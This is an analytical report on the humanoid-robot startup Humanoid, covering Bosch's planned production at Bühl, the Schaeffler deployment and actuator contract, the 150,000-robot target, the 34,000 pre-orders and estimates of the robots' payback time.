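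Production at Bühl will start too late to supply Humanoid's first deployment, planned at Schaeffler from December 2026 to June 2027. Humanoid has not named another manufacturer for those robots, so it will presumably build them itself, most likely in Vancouver or Boston, where it made its earlier hardware. If a serious fault appears near the end of the deployment, engineers will have about two months to fix it before Gamma goes into production.

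The robots may eventually contain Bosch parts. In May the companies agreed to explore using Bosch actuators, drives and sensors in future versions, according to Robotics 24/7's *Humanoid, Bosch partner to scale humanoid robot production* (2026). Three months later a Bosch spokesperson said the company was still looking into it. Bühl's experience with electric motors should help, but a robot's elbow may have to work for 20 hours a day, whereas a car-window motor runs for a few seconds at a time. Bosch could also supply less than half of the actuators Humanoid needs, because Schaeffler is to supply the rest.

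### The target of 150,000 robots

Humanoid's target for 2030 is 150,000 robots. If the 2027 plan is for 500 robots or fewer, that is at least 300 times as many. Bosch has not promised to build them all, and Humanoid expects to use several manufacturers.

The 150,000 figure is probably one year's output rather than a running total, though the sources don't make this entirely clear. Humanoid.guide writes of producing 150,000 robots "in 2030". Koetsier, who interviewed Sokolov for Forbes, writes of plans "to scale production to an ambitious 150,000 units by 2030". That wording is looser, but "scale production to" normally refers to a rate, which also suggests yearly output.

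The difference turns out to matter little. Starting from 500 robots in 2027, the yearly reading requires output to multiply each year by

(150,000 / 500)^(1/3) = 6.7.

If the 150,000 is the total for 2027 to 2030, the yearly growth factor *g* has to satisfy

500 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³) = 150,000,

which gives *g* = 6.3. The total is so dominated by the last year that Humanoid would still need to build about 126,000 robots in 2030. There is also a stricter reading, in which "by 2030" means before the year begins. Output would then have to grow almost 17-fold in each of two years.

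| Year | 150,000 in 2030 alone | 150,000 in total by the end of 2030 | 150,000 in total by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 (assumed) | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 2028 | 3,300 | 3,200 | 8,400 |
| 2029 | 22,400 | 20,000 | 141,100 |
| 2030 | 150,000 | 126,300 | – |
| Growth per year | 6.7 times | 6.3 times | 16.8 times |

These factors slightly overstate the growth Humanoid needs, because Bühl will run for only five months in 2027. At the same pace, it would build 1,200 robots in a full year, and output would need to grow fivefold each year from there to reach 150,000 in 2030.

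Even that is faster than AgiBot, the world's largest maker, has managed recently. AgiBot delivered more than 5,100 robots in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *Agibot to soon hit 10,000 humanoid robot milestone* (2026). It delivered roughly 14,600 in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, it would deliver about 19,500 over the full year, nearly four times its 2025 total.

The first part of Humanoid's plan is not absurd by this standard. AgiBot took more than two years to build its first 5,000 robots, according to the Shanghai government. On the yearly reading, Humanoid would pass 5,000 in early 2029, about a year and a half after production starts at Bühl. The last step is much harder to believe. Humanoid would have to go from about 22,000 robots in 2029 to 150,000 in 2030, about three times Counterpoint's forecast for worldwide shipments in 2026. Building that many would take 15 factories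 the size of the Chinese one.

Two competitors with more money plan to reach large volumes sooner. Hyundai, which owns the robot maker Boston Dynamics, plans to build 30,000 Atlas robots a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026), and it can use them in its own car plants. On the yearly reading, Humanoid would build about 3,300 robots in 2028. Curry reports that Neura is aiming for more than 10,000 humanoid robots by 2027. By the end of the decade, Neura is aiming for over a million robots a year, far more than Humanoid, though that figure includes robotic arms.

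An older figure of 100,000 robots by 2031 seems to come from Koetsier, who estimated in *Humanoid’s 1,000+ Robot Deal with Schaeffler Hints At 100,000 Units By 2031* how many robots could be built over five years with the actuators Schaeffler expects to supply. Humanoid.guide describes the figure as production capacity that Humanoid can use through its European partners, but there is no sign that Bosch has set aside capacity to build that many robots. The figure can therefore make Humanoid's target look better supported than it is.

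Money is another obstacle. At McKinsey's lowest figure of $30,000 per robot, the parts for 150,000 robots would cost $4.5 billion, about 30 times the Series A. Mass production should lower that cost, and customers who buy their robots would cover much of it, but Humanoid would need large loans or further funding rounds for any robots it rents out. The target is best read as an ambition for investors. The plan for several hundred robots in 2027 is firmer because it has a factory and a date.

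### Why Bosch builds another company's robot

Bosch has no humanoid robot of its own and doesn't intend to develop one. In June 2026 it presented itself as a supplier of the "brain and nervous system" of other companies' robots, according to DPA's *German auto supplier Bosch investing heavily in automation, robotics* (2026). The carmakers that buy most of its products are in crisis, and Stefan Hartung, then its chief executive, said robotics could become a business worth billions.

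Humanoid is one of several Bosch partners. Bosch's *BCW 2026* (2026) also mentions Neura and unnamed American and Chinese companies, and says Bosch is bringing startups' prototypes to production scale. For Neura, Bosch records human movements with sensor-equipped suits to provide training data for the robots. According to Krischke in *Schunk and Bosch*, Robert Bosch Robotics is also working with the German gripper maker Schunk on an industrial hand meant to fit various humanoid robots.

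Hartung illustrated the appeal of selling parts with a calculation about touch. He said humans have 4 million touch sensors, and that four years of worldwide sensor production would barely be enough to give 12,500 robots as many. No robot maker is planning to use that many, but the basic point is sound, because a company that sells sensors to every robot maker doesn't need to know which one will succeed.

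Xpert.Digital, a German marketing consultancy, is much more critical. Its article *Bosch and robotics* argues that Bosch, once a pioneer, has reduced itself to a contract manufacturer. In 2014 Bosch presented APAS, a mobile robot that could work next to people without a safety barrier. More than 120 sensors in its skin detected a person's approach and stopped the robot before it touched anyone. Bosch later gave up the project and bought a majority stake in a Danish maker of robot arms. In 2026 it agreed to hand over its ACTIVE Shuttle, a driverless factory vehicle, to Neura.

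Xpert.Digital's main objection to the Humanoid deal is that Humanoid will keep most of the recordings its robots make at work, which can be used to train the next version of the software. Humanoid will also keep most of the customer relationship, while Bosch will get a manufacturing margin. The objection is serious because Humanoid's own plan depends on robots learning from their failures at customers' sites. Bosch has data from more than 230 plants of its own, but recordings of ordinary production can't replace recordings of robot failures, such as a dropped tote.

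The history is less convincing as evidence that Bosch should have built its own humanoid. Xpert.Digital writes that APAS paid for itself in under a year, but was comparatively expensive and sold less than expected. If customers got their money back that quickly, price can't have been the only reason for the weak sales. That a good robot found too few buyers is also a reason for Bosch to let a startup take the risk this time.

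Bosch lost €363 million after tax in 2025, its first loss since 2009, and is cutting about 22,000 jobs in its German car-parts business, according to Xpert.Digital. It cannot easily afford an expensive failure. Developing a humanoid robot could cost hundreds of millions of euros before the first sale, while building Humanoid's robots requires much less money. The plan has continued since Hartung stepped down at the end of June.

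The contract will have little effect on Bosch's finances for now. Even if Bosch received €100,000 for each of 500 robots, which is probably too high, the €50 million would be about 0.05% of its annual sales of €91 billion. But Bosch can gain experience of building humanoid robots in 2027, and could then offer that experience to Humanoid's competitors.

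## The Schaeffler contract: customer, supplier and shareholder

Humanoid has announced a binding order from only one customer, Schaeffler. Under the agreement of 13 May 2026, Schaeffler will pay to use wheeled robots in its factories, and Humanoid will buy actuators from Schaeffler. Schaeffler also became a shareholder ten weeks later.

### The first phase

Humanoid aims to place a four-digit number of robots in Schaeffler's factories around the world by 2032. The first phase runs from December 2026 to June 2027 at two German sites. At Herzogenaurach, Schaeffler's home town, the robots will handle boxes in live production. At Schweinfurt, the robots will spend three months in demonstrations and integration tests, then three months on site, where they have to run stably and continuously at close to full production scale.

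Humanoid describes only the second half of the Schweinfurt programme as "on-site", so the first half may take place partly elsewhere, perhaps at a replica workstation like the one it built before the Siemens trial. In that case, Schweinfurt might not get a robot before March 2027. Neither Humanoid nor Schaeffler has announced how many robots will take part in the first phase.

Three months on site would be a much harder test than any trial Humanoid has reported. A robot working one eight-hour shift on each of 65 working days would run for 520 hours, compared with at most 80 at Siemens. That is long enough for some parts to wear out and for the engineers to leave the site.

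By early December 2026, neither company had announced the start of the first phase, and Humanoid had not announced the launch of Beta. Both were due by 31 December, so neither was late yet. The first phase may have started without an announcement, though Humanoid usually publicises its trials.

The two deadlines depend on each other, because Humanoid said in January that the first deployments would use Beta robots. If Beta is late, the company could send Alphas instead, but Schaeffler would then be testing a prototype that Humanoid is about to replace.

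### What "binding" and "phased" commit each side to

The companies have not published the contract, which Humanoid describes as "binding, phased". Either side can enforce a binding contract, but when the work is phased, each phase normally depends on the results of the one before.

Humanoid wrote that the agreement "targets" a four-digit number of robots, and that the companies will keep assessing performance after the initial stages. Schaeffler has probably committed to the first phase and agreed terms for the later ones, with a right to stop buying robots if it is dissatisfied with them. The contract could be stricter and oblige Schaeffler to take a minimum number once the robots pass their tests. Under the less strict arrangement, Schaeffler could turn down robots that work well but cost too much.

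Humanoid has to maintain and support the robots, connect them to the fleet software, manage their performance and meet Schaeffler's safety and IT security requirements. In January the companies listed six criteria for judging the first deployments: performance, efficiency, availability, reliability, serviceability and ease of integration. They gave no thresholds, which could matter a lot. Availability of 95% allows 24 minutes of downtime in an eight-hour shift, while 99% allows less than five.

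Robot-as-a-Service keeps Schaeffler's risk low. If the robots fail, Schaeffler can presumably stop paying and return them, leaving Humanoid with used machines. Under the January plan, Humanoid would offer Robot-as-a-Service only after the Beta robots had passed validation, starting with the Gamma generation. The plan also let Schaeffler choose to buy robots outright later. The May announcement applies Robot-as-a-Service to the whole agreement, so it is unclear whether Schaeffler pays the full fee, or anything, for the Beta robots.

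### Up to 1,850 robots for $300 million

In January the companies planned to deploy hundreds of robots over five years. By May they had raised this to a four-digit number, although they had published no new trial results from Schaeffler's factories in between. eWeek's *Schaeffler Eyes 1,000+ Humanoid Robots Across Global Factories by 2032* (2026) reported the new figure as "1,000+", while Reuters' *Humanoid signs major deal to deploy wheeled robots at Schaeffler factories* (2026) reported "thousands", as did Humanoid's own headline.

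The most precise figures come from The Information's unnamed source. Humanoid is to deliver up to 1,850 robots over five years for a total of $300 million, according to 周, who relayed the report. If that is right, "thousands" is an exaggeration. The average is

$300 million / 1,850 = about $162,000 per robot.

This is the price of the whole service, not a purchase price. The hourly cost depends on how long each robot works. If the robots arrive evenly over the five years, each is in service for an average of two and a half years, and Schaeffler pays about $65,000 a year per robot. That is $13 an hour if a robot works 20 hours a day, 250 days a year, or $32 if it works a single eight-hour shift on those days.

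Agility charges $10 to $25 an hour for Digit, so Humanoid's price looks competitive only if its robots work long days. If the robot is half as fast as a person, as UBTech's robots are at best, even $13 an hour becomes $26 for the work a person does in an hour. That may still appeal to Schaeffler in Germany, where it complains of high labour costs.

The source also said that Humanoid's orders take effect only once its robots meet standards for performance and stability. 周 reports this condition after mentioning more than 10,000 robots on order, so it is unclear whether it applies to the Schaeffler contract, though it would fit a phased agreement. If it does apply, little of the $300 million is secure yet.

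The $300 million would bring Humanoid an average of $60 million a year over five years. That is substantial for a company with no reported robot revenue, but less than a third of the $206 million a year it would need to justify its valuation at Fanuc's ratio of market value to sales. The fees also have to cover building the robots. At McKinsey's range of $30,000 to $150,000 per robot, parts for 1,850 robots would cost between $56 million and $278 million. At the upper end, only about $22 million would be left for assembly and five years of service.

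### A million actuators

The second part of the agreement runs for five years. Schaeffler is to cover more than half of Humanoid's demand for joint actuators for its wheeled robots through 2031, and Humanoid expects this to add up to a seven-digit number, so at least one million. If each Alpha needs 29 actuators and Schaeffler supplies all of them, a million are enough for

1,000,000 / 29 = about 34,500 robots.

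If Schaeffler supplies only half of each robot's actuators, or 14.5 per robot, there are enough for 69,000 robots. Koetsier's estimate of 100,000 is higher because he counted fewer joints. He assumed that only 18 to 22 joints per robot were of a kind Schaeffler would supply, according to humanoid.guide's *Humanoid expands Schaeffler humanoid deployment to 1,000 robots*. At 20 joints and a half share, each robot uses ten Schaeffler actuators. All three estimates are a little too high, since some actuators will be spares. Humanoid.guide at first reported the 100,000 as capacity set aside at Bosch, but withdrew the claim on 29 July.

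Even if every joint of Schaeffler's 1,850 robots had a Schaeffler actuator, the fleet would use only 53,650, or about 5% of the million actuators. The other 95% would have to go into robots for other customers, and no binding orders from them have been announced.

The seven-digit actuator figure is based on a forecast of how many robots Humanoid will sell. The company has agreed only to buy more than half of the actuators it needs from Schaeffler, however many that is. If Humanoid built 5,000 wheeled robots by the end of 2031, half of their actuators would come to 72,500. If it followed the steep path to 150,000 robots in 2030, it would need about 2.6 million from Schaeffler by the end of that year. The forecast is consistent with Humanoid's production target but doesn't independently support it, because both numbers probably come from the same plan.

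Schaeffler's order figures are another reason for caution, because they probably include only part of the million actuators for Humanoid. Hochwarth's *Bei Schaeffler montieren Humanoide, was andere Roboter bewegt* (2026) reports that Schaeffler put its orders for humanoid robotics at about €400 million in October 2026. Tech Times, cited by Humanoid.guide, estimates that actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid robot's parts. Applying that share to McKinsey's range and 29 joints gives roughly $400 to $3,100 per actuator. Even at the lowest price, a million actuators would account for nearly all of the €400 million, and Schaeffler is in contact with about 45 makers of humanoid robots.

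Schaeffler is only now starting to make such parts in large numbers. It has finished testing a new strain wave gearbox, a compact type in which a thin, flexible gear ring bends as it turns. Series production is to begin in 2027, first in Germany, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Schaeffler prévoit la production en série de réducteurs pour robots humanoïdes* (2026). That would fit the August 2027 start at Bühl. But The Robot Report notes that Schaeffler also showed an actuator with a planetary gearbox in January. Neither company has announced which type Humanoid will use.

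### Money that goes in a circle

Schaeffler has bought shares in Humanoid and will pay for its robots, and Humanoid will use some of the money to buy Schaeffler's actuators. A fairly modest part of what Schaeffler spends on its own fleet comes back to it this way. By the same cost estimates, half the actuators in a robot are worth $6,000 to $45,000, or 4% to 28% of the $162,000 that Schaeffler pays.

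Schaeffler's stronger incentive is to help Humanoid sell robots to other customers. Supplying a million actuators would bring Schaeffler at least $400 million, more than it is due to spend on Humanoid's robots. A large order from a well-known manufacturer can help Humanoid win those customers.

This arrangement has advantages for both companies. A customer that also owns shares is less likely to cancel after the first bad month and more likely to send its own engineers to find out what went wrong. Schaeffler's factories give Humanoid working conditions that a lab can't reproduce, and the companies plan to collect training data for Schaeffler's own jobs, partly by operating robots remotely. Schaeffler can see how its actuators wear before other robot makers report problems. The companies also want to explore developing the next generation of actuators together.

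The drawback is that Schaeffler's order is weaker evidence of demand than one from an independent customer, who would mainly ask whether the robot does the job more cheaply than a person or a simpler machine. Schaeffler could come out ahead even if the robots lost money in its factories, because a working fleet advertises its actuators and raises the value of its stake in Humanoid. It can also afford the experiment. Its sales were €17.48 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so $60 million a year is about 0.2% of its annual revenue.

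The order of events weakens the objection a little. Schaeffler signed the contract when Humanoid had no outside investors, and after seeing the robot work in its own trial. But the investment and contract talks may well have overlapped.

On balance, the contract shows that an experienced manufacturer considers the robots worth a long test. It is much weaker evidence of what a company would pay for them if it held no shares in Humanoid and had no parts to sell it.

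### The other robots in Schaeffler's factories

Schaeffler has made similar deals with Humanoid's competitors. Under a November 2025 deal, it plans to use a "mid-four-digit number" of Neura's robots by 2035 and will supply a large share of Neura's actuators, according to *Schaeffler and Neura Robotics Form Forward-Looking Technology Partnership* (2025). Five months later, Hexagon, a Swedish measurement technology group with a robotics division in Zurich, announced that Schaeffler would take at least 1,000 of its AEON robots by 2032 (Hexagon, 2026). Schaeffler also supplies actuators for the AEON robots.

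| Robot maker | Robots for Schaeffler | Deadline | Actuators from Schaeffler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid (UK) | Four-digit number; up to 1,850 in one report | 2032 | More than half of those for wheeled robots |
| Hexagon (Sweden) | At least 1,000 | 2032 | Yes, share not published |
| Neura (Germany) | Mid-four-digit number, or about 4,000 to 6,000 | 2035 | "A major share" |
| Agility (US) | Already at work in South Carolina; total not published | – | – |
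| ROKAE (China) | At least one at Taicang in China | – | – |

The first three plans add up to between 6,000 and 9,000 robots, or 60 to 90 for each of Schaeffler's roughly 100 plants. They also cast doubt on Humanoid's claim in its funding announcement that its Schaeffler contract is the industry's largest publicly announced commercial agreement. Neura's agreement is two to three times as large if Humanoid's is for 1,850 robots. Humanoid's four-digit number is a target, as Neura's is, although Humanoid could argue that its contract is binding, whereas Schaeffler only "plans" to use Neura's robots.

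Hexagon may be Humanoid's most direct rival. Its AEON robot has legs that end in wheels, so it can roll across a flat floor and still climb stairs, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Hexagon Is Putting 1,000 Humanoid Robots In Schaeffler Factories*. Arnaud Robert, who runs Hexagon's robotics division, told Koetsier that the fleet's robots would be able to switch tasks as needs change, and that each site would need its own preparation. Schaeffler and Hexagon train AEON on tasks from Schaeffler's factories in a separate "Humanoid Gym". The training is also meant to teach Schaeffler's staff to operate and train the robots, according to Hexagon Robotics' *Towards Factory Deployment*. Humanoid's contract leaves more of that work to Humanoid.

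In China, Schaeffler already uses humanoid robots for more delicate work. On 20 October 2026 it opened a factory at Taicang where six of them help to make joint modules for other humanoid robots. They sort, assemble, test, label and pack parts at a line with five assembly stations, Hochwarth reports. A company photograph shows a robot made by ROKAE, but the others may come from different manufacturers. Schaeffler has published no speeds or error rates, so it is unclear how much of the work the robots do well. Humanoid's contract, by contrast, starts with box handling, with assembly and packaging to come later.

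Schaeffler is also trying to make robots easier to swap. On 22 October it announced a software platform with the German company Wandelbots that is meant to control industrial arms, mobile robots and humanoids from different makers. Engineers would develop a skill once, store it in a library and reuse it at other plants. The companies aim to cut the lifetime cost of automation by up to 40%, but there is no timetable for the full roll-out, according to MHW Magazine's *Schaeffler targets 40% cut in automation costs with AI robotics deal*. If the platform works, a plant could replace one maker's robot with another's without starting again, which would help Humanoid get into more plants but also make its own robots easier to replace.

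The competition makes Schaeffler's later decisions more informative than its first order. Schaeffler sells actuators to Humanoid, Hexagon and Neura, so as a supplier it has no clear reason to favour any of them, and it has invested in both Humanoid and Neura. If it gives Humanoid more work than the others after June 2027, the most likely reason will be that Humanoid's robots are better or cheaper.

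### The job cuts of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, a few weeks before the first robots were due, Schaeffler announced that it would cut another 3,460 jobs in Europe, including about 2,660 in Germany, or roughly one in twelve of its jobs there. *3460 Stellen weg* (Ciupek, 2026) reports that the cuts affect 16 sites, five of which are to close, and will mostly take place in 2027 and 2028. In August, Schaeffler had already announced about 1,300 job cuts in Germany through partial retirement for employees born in 1971 or earlier (Eurofound, 2026).

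There is no evidence that robots caused these cuts. Schaeffler blames weak demand for cars with combustion engines, the slow growth of electric cars and stronger competition. It also says it has too many layers of management and unusually high staff costs in Germany. The plants at Dortmund and Morbach, which are to close, make parts for combustion engines. Schaeffler's electric car business lost €571 million in nine months, before interest, tax and special items. That is far more than Schaeffler could save with a first batch of robots that move boxes.

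The robots could still replace people later, because high staff costs are a reason to buy robots as well as to cut jobs. If each of the 1,850 robots moved a quarter more totes in 20 hours than a worker does in one shift, as in the earlier example, they would do the daily work of around 2,300 people. That assumption is optimistic, and Schaeffler would spread the robots over factories on several continents.

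The cuts also fit poorly with Humanoid's sales pitch, which relies on a shortage of workers. Its most important customer currently has more workers than it wants, at least in Germany. A company can still have a surplus in one town, where it is closing an engine-parts plant, and a shortage in another, where it can't fill the night shift. The partial retirements will also remove many of Schaeffler's older workers. But at Herzogenaurach and Schweinfurt, the robots will arrive while people at the same sites are losing their jobs. The robots will need staff to free jammed boxes and report faults, and some may be reluctant to help.

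## What the 34,000 pre-orders are worth

Apart from the Schaeffler contract, Humanoid's main evidence of demand is a list of more than 34,000 pre-orders, which it values at about $2.4 billion. None of them obliges a customer to buy a robot. Artem Sokolov gave Reuters both figures on 13 May 2026, the day of the Schaeffler announcement, and confirmed them to Forbes in September. The Next Web pointed out in July that nobody had independently verified the count. Humanoid has not published the customers' names or the terms of the pre-orders.

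### How the count grew

| Date | Pre-orders | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Up to 2,000, from one customer | Interview with Nugent |
| January 2026 | 20,500 | Humanoid's announcement about Nvidia technology |
| Spring 2026 | More than 30,000 | Company documentary, according to LA Weekly |
| 13 May 2026 | About 34,000 | Reuters |
| July 2026 | Roughly 34,000 | GamesBeat |
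| September 2026 | More than 34,000 | Forbes, according to Humanoid.guide |

The list grew by at least 18,500 robots in the six months to January 2026, when Humanoid had only prototypes to show. That took it to four times the company's end-of-2025 target of 5,000 non-binding orders, which don't commit customers to paying. Humanoid had also wanted 1,000 binding orders by the end of 2025, but it didn't announce its first binding contract until May 2026.

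The pre-order count hardly changed from May to September, even though Humanoid announced its deal with Bosch and its $1.35 billion valuation in that time. There may have been little new interest, or the company may have stopped updating the number. In its July funding announcement, Humanoid didn't mention the 34,000 figure and referred only to "one of the strongest pipelines in the industry".

The number of companies behind the pre-orders is also unclear. Seventeen agreements like the first one, for up to 2,000 robots each, would account for all 34,000. GamesBeat reported that Humanoid had completed nine industrial deployments by July, presumably including its trials. If all the pre-orders came from nine customers, they would average almost 3,800 robots each, about twice the largest figure reported for Schaeffler's contract. So either a few customers have pre-ordered very large numbers of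 robots, or many of the companies have never tried one.

The first agreement also uses the words "up to", so its figure is a maximum. If the other agreements also set maximums and Humanoid added them together, 34,000 is the most these customers might take, and they could order far fewer without changing their plans.

### What a pre-order commits a customer to

Humanoid has not said whether customers pay a deposit. *NEO humanoid designed for household use, available for preorder* (Oitzman, 2025) reports that another robot maker, 1X, was accepting deposits for its household robot, with delivery planned for 2026. Even a small deposit discourages people who are only curious. A 1% deposit on all of Humanoid's pre-orders would have brought in $24 million, which the company would have had good reason to mention to investors.

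The pre-orders probably involve some paperwork. Nugent described the first as an agreement with one international company, which suggests a signed document such as a letter of intent. But a customer that signs a non-binding letter doesn't need a right to cancel, because it can decide not to order. Such letters may not fix a price either. Humanoid declined to give Nugent its prices in 2025 and still hadn't published any when it announced its funding a year later.

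A pre-order of this kind costs the customer almost nothing and doesn't oblige it to buy. If the robots turn out well and are scarce, the customer may have a place near the front of the queue. It therefore makes sense for a customer to reserve more robots than it expects to need, and from several makers at once. Schaeffler has made deals with at least three competing companies, and a warehouse operator signing non-binding letters has even less reason to commit to one. Several robot makers could be counting the same job among their pre-orders.

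Sokolov told Reuters that Humanoid planned to deliver all the pre-ordered robots over the next three years, which means by about May 2029. That doesn't fit the company's production plans. If output grew steadily from 500 robots in 2027 to 150,000 in 2030, Humanoid would have built at most about 15,000 by the middle of 2029, less than half the number ordered. Many customers would have to wait until early 2030, and those that reserved robots in 2026 may well have different plans by then.

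### The 10,000 conditional orders

In July, an unnamed source gave The Information a much lower number. According to 周, who relayed the report, Humanoid had orders for more than 10,000 robots, and those orders take effect only if the robots meet performance and stability standards.

A conditional order can be worth much more than a non-binding one. If the contract requires the customer to buy once the robot passes a test, the seller's main risk is technical. A customer with a non-binding pre-order can decline to buy even if the robot passes every test.

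The gap is most likely there because the 10,000 are the firmer pre-orders. Some customers may have signed agreements with test criteria, while the rest only expressed interest. The 10,000 could also be the total of the minimum quantities in agreements whose maximums add up to 34,000. It is less likely that the 10,000 figure is out of date, because the count had passed 20,000 in January and the same source had details of the Schaeffler contract, which was only two months old.

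The first explanation is a little doubtful because Humanoid.guide reports that Sokolov acknowledged to Forbes that the whole list was non-binding, with no exception for 10,000 firmer orders. He may have been simplifying, or the source may have made loose agreements sound firmer than they were. 周 was also summarising another outlet's report of what one anonymous person said, so the exact wording shouldn't be relied on too heavily. The 10,000 may also include Schaeffler's robots, which would leave more than 8,000 for everyone else.

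At the average value of Humanoid's pre-orders, 10,000 robots would be worth about $706 million.

### $70,600 once, or every year?

Dividing the value of the list by the number of robots gives the average:

$2.4 billion / 34,000 = about $70,600 per robot.

Reuters reported that the pre-orders represented roughly $2.4 billion in "future annual recurring revenue", which means yearly income from customers who keep paying, as with a subscription. On this reading, Humanoid expects to earn $70,600 from each robot every year. But the $70,600 looks like a price, and most reports treat it as one. GamesBeat and Humanoid.guide both call the $2.4 billion a "commercial pipeline", which normally means the total value of possible sales.

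The difference is large. A customer that used a robot for five years would pay $353,000 instead of $70,600.

We can check this against the Schaeffler contract, under which Schaeffler reportedly pays about $162,000 per robot, more than twice the average for the pre-orders. If $70,600 is a purchase price, the other $91,400 has to be for service. Over an average of two and a half years, that is about $36,600 a year, or about half the price of the robot. That seems too much, even though the fee covers a lot, including round-the-clock support and updates, and Humanoid takes the risk that Schaeffler returns the robots.

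If the pre-order average of $70,600 is a yearly fee, most of the discrepancy disappears, because Schaeffler's yearly cost of about $65,000 per robot is within a tenth of it. The $65,000 figure assumes that Schaeffler's robots arrive evenly over five years. If most came late and stayed only a year and a half on average, the yearly fee would be $108,000.

A purchase price of $70,600 would also be surprisingly low. The parts for a humanoid robot typically cost $30,000 to $150,000, so Humanoid would make money only if its parts cost close to the low end of that range. Matrix Robotics, a Shanghai startup, charges around $99,000 for its MATRIX-3, according to Fortune. Humanoid would be selling a German-built robot for almost 30% less than that.

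However, the $2.4 billion may not be a yearly figure. If customers were going to pay that much each year, five years of service would be worth $12 billion, and startups usually advertise the larger number. Humanoid also plans to sell some robots outright, which brings in no recurring revenue. Even the Schaeffler partnership, as first announced, allowed for purchases at later stages, according to Drives & Controls (2026). The $2.4 billion may therefore mix yearly fees with purchase prices.

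Other differences could explain part of the gap under either reading. Schaeffler is due to get some of the earliest robots, which cost the most to build, while most of the pre-orders are for later ones. Some customers may want simple grippers and others five-fingered hands with many more motors. The yearly reading is more likely because it comes from Reuters' account of what Sokolov said and fits the only contract with a reported price.

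### Can a robot pay for itself in a year?

Humanoid is aiming for its robots to pay for themselves in about a year, Koetsier reports. It has not published the calculation behind this target, but the payback time of a robot that a customer buys is easy to estimate:

payback in years = *P* / (*H* × *w* × *r* − *m*).

*P* is the price of the robot, *H* is the number of hours it works in a year, and *w* is the cost of an hour of human labour. The robot's output relative to a person's is *r*, so a robot half as fast as a worker has an *r* of 0.5. The yearly cost of support, energy and supervision is *m*. The part in brackets is what the customer saves each year.

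*P* is $70,600 if that figure is a purchase price, the reading that favours Humanoid. *H* is 2,000 hours with one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year, and 4,000 with two shifts.

Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the average cost of an hour's work in industry and services at €43.40 in 2024, including employers' social security contributions, or about $50 at $1.15 to the euro. Wages have risen since, but the average includes engineers and managers, who cost more than people who move boxes, so $50 probably overstates the hourly cost of the labor a robot would replace.

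The cost of running the robot is mostly guesswork. Suppose maintenance and electricity cost $3.33 per working hour, or nearly a tenth of the purchase price per year for a robot working one shift. The cost of supervision depends on how often the robot fails. In the earlier example, an attendant could look after about 30 robots with a 99% success rate but only three with a 90% rate. At $50 an hour, the attendant adds $1.67 per robot-hour at the 99% rate and $16.67 at the 90% rate, which brings the total to $5 or $20 an hour.

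| Shifts and supervision | Yearly running cost (*m*) | Payback at half human speed (*r* = 0.5) | Payback at human speed (*r* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shift, 30 robots per attendant | $10,000 | 1.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Two shifts, 30 robots per attendant | $20,000 | 0.9 years | 0.4 years |
| One shift, 3 robots per attendant | $40,000 | 7.1 years | 1.2 years |
| Two shifts, 3 robots per attendant | $80,000 | 3.5 years | 0.6 years |

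Humanoid's target is more plausible than it sounds. A reliable robot working at half a person's speed would pay for itself in under 11 months on two shifts a day, or in almost two years on one.

To pay for itself within a year, the robot has to save at least its own price in that time, which means that

*r* ≥ (*P* + *m*) / (*H* × *w*).

With 30 robots per attendant, a robot needs to reach 81% of human output on one shift, or 45% on two. UBTech says its robots reach 30% to 50% of human output in certain tasks, so only the top of that range is enough, and only on two shifts.

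Reliability matters even more at low speeds. A robot that works at half human speed saves $25 of labour an hour, and if it needs a third of an attendant's time, $20 of that goes on running costs. Humanoid's success rate above 90% at Siemens is therefore not enough by itself to judge the economics, because the robot could take years to pay for itself at 91% but might take one year at 99%.

The formula omits some costs. A customer may have to connect the robot to its own software, change the workstation and pay for a safety assessment. If this added $30,000 per robot, the robot would need to reach 60% of human output on two shifts. If the workers it replaced cost $35 an hour instead of $50, it would need to reach 65%, even without the extra $30,000.

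The formula also assumes that the factory can use every hour the robot saves. A half-speed robot on one shift does half of one person's work, but the factory can't cut half a job. It needs a second robot or other tasks for that person. This is easier in a large warehouse where dozens of people do the same job than at a single factory workstation.

If the $70,600 is a yearly fee, the customer has almost no upfront cost to recover, so the robot is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs each year. The fee includes maintenance, so the customer's only other costs are the attendant and a little electricity. With 30 robots per attendant, a half-speed robot on one shift would save about $46,700 a year before the fee, leaving the customer $23,900 worse off. On two shifts, the customer would be $22,700 better off. With three robots per attendant, the customer would lose money even on two shifts.

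So the claimed one-year payback is realistic only if the robot costs customers about $70,600, works at least two shifts and rarely needs help. Humanoid has not published a price, and its published trials are too short to show whether the robot can meet the other two conditions.

### How much revenue the list could bring

Nobody outside Humanoid can say what share of the pre-orders will become sales. The table below illustrates the revenue at three arbitrary shares and is not a forecast.

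| Pre-orders that become sales | Robots | Revenue if $70,600 is a one-off price | Revenue if it is a yearly fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,700 | $120 million in total | $120 million a year |
| 25% | 8,500 | $600 million in total | $600 million a year |
| 75% | 25,500 | $1.8 billion in total | $1.8 billion a year |

The yearly fees in the last column assume that all the robots are in service at the same time.

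Humanoid would need about $206 million a year in revenue to justify its valuation at Fanuc's ratio of market value to sales. If it sells the robots outright over three years, it has to turn about a quarter of the pre-orders into sales. If it rents them out at $70,600 a year each, it needs 2,900 robots, or fewer than 9% of the pre-orders. The investment therefore looks much safer if it rents the robots out, provided customers accept such a high fee.

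The figure in the 5% row is close to the size of the Schaeffler contract, which is for up to 1,850 robots. Another contract of that size would be worth more to Humanoid than another 10,000 pre-orders.

The number of pre-orders hardly matters for the next two years. Selling 500 robots in 2027 would take only 1.5% of the pre-orders, and Schaeffler alone could use that many. If production grew steadily toward its 2030 target, Humanoid would have built about 3,800 robots by the end of 2028, or 11% of the number pre-ordered. It would not need commitments for tens of thousands of robots until 2029, when today's letters will be three years old.

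### Whether the demand is real

According to Humanoid.guide, Sokolov told Forbes that the pre-orders are a good sign of customer interest and that no competitor at a similar stage has a better list. He doesn't claim that they are sales. Big companies usually involve lawyers and purchasing staff before they sign even a non-binding letter, so 34,000 pre-orders probably took more effort to collect than the same number of clicks on a website. Schaeffler went from a trial to a binding contract with Humanoid in seven months. If other customers follow the same path, the list is a reasonable guide to where sales will come from.

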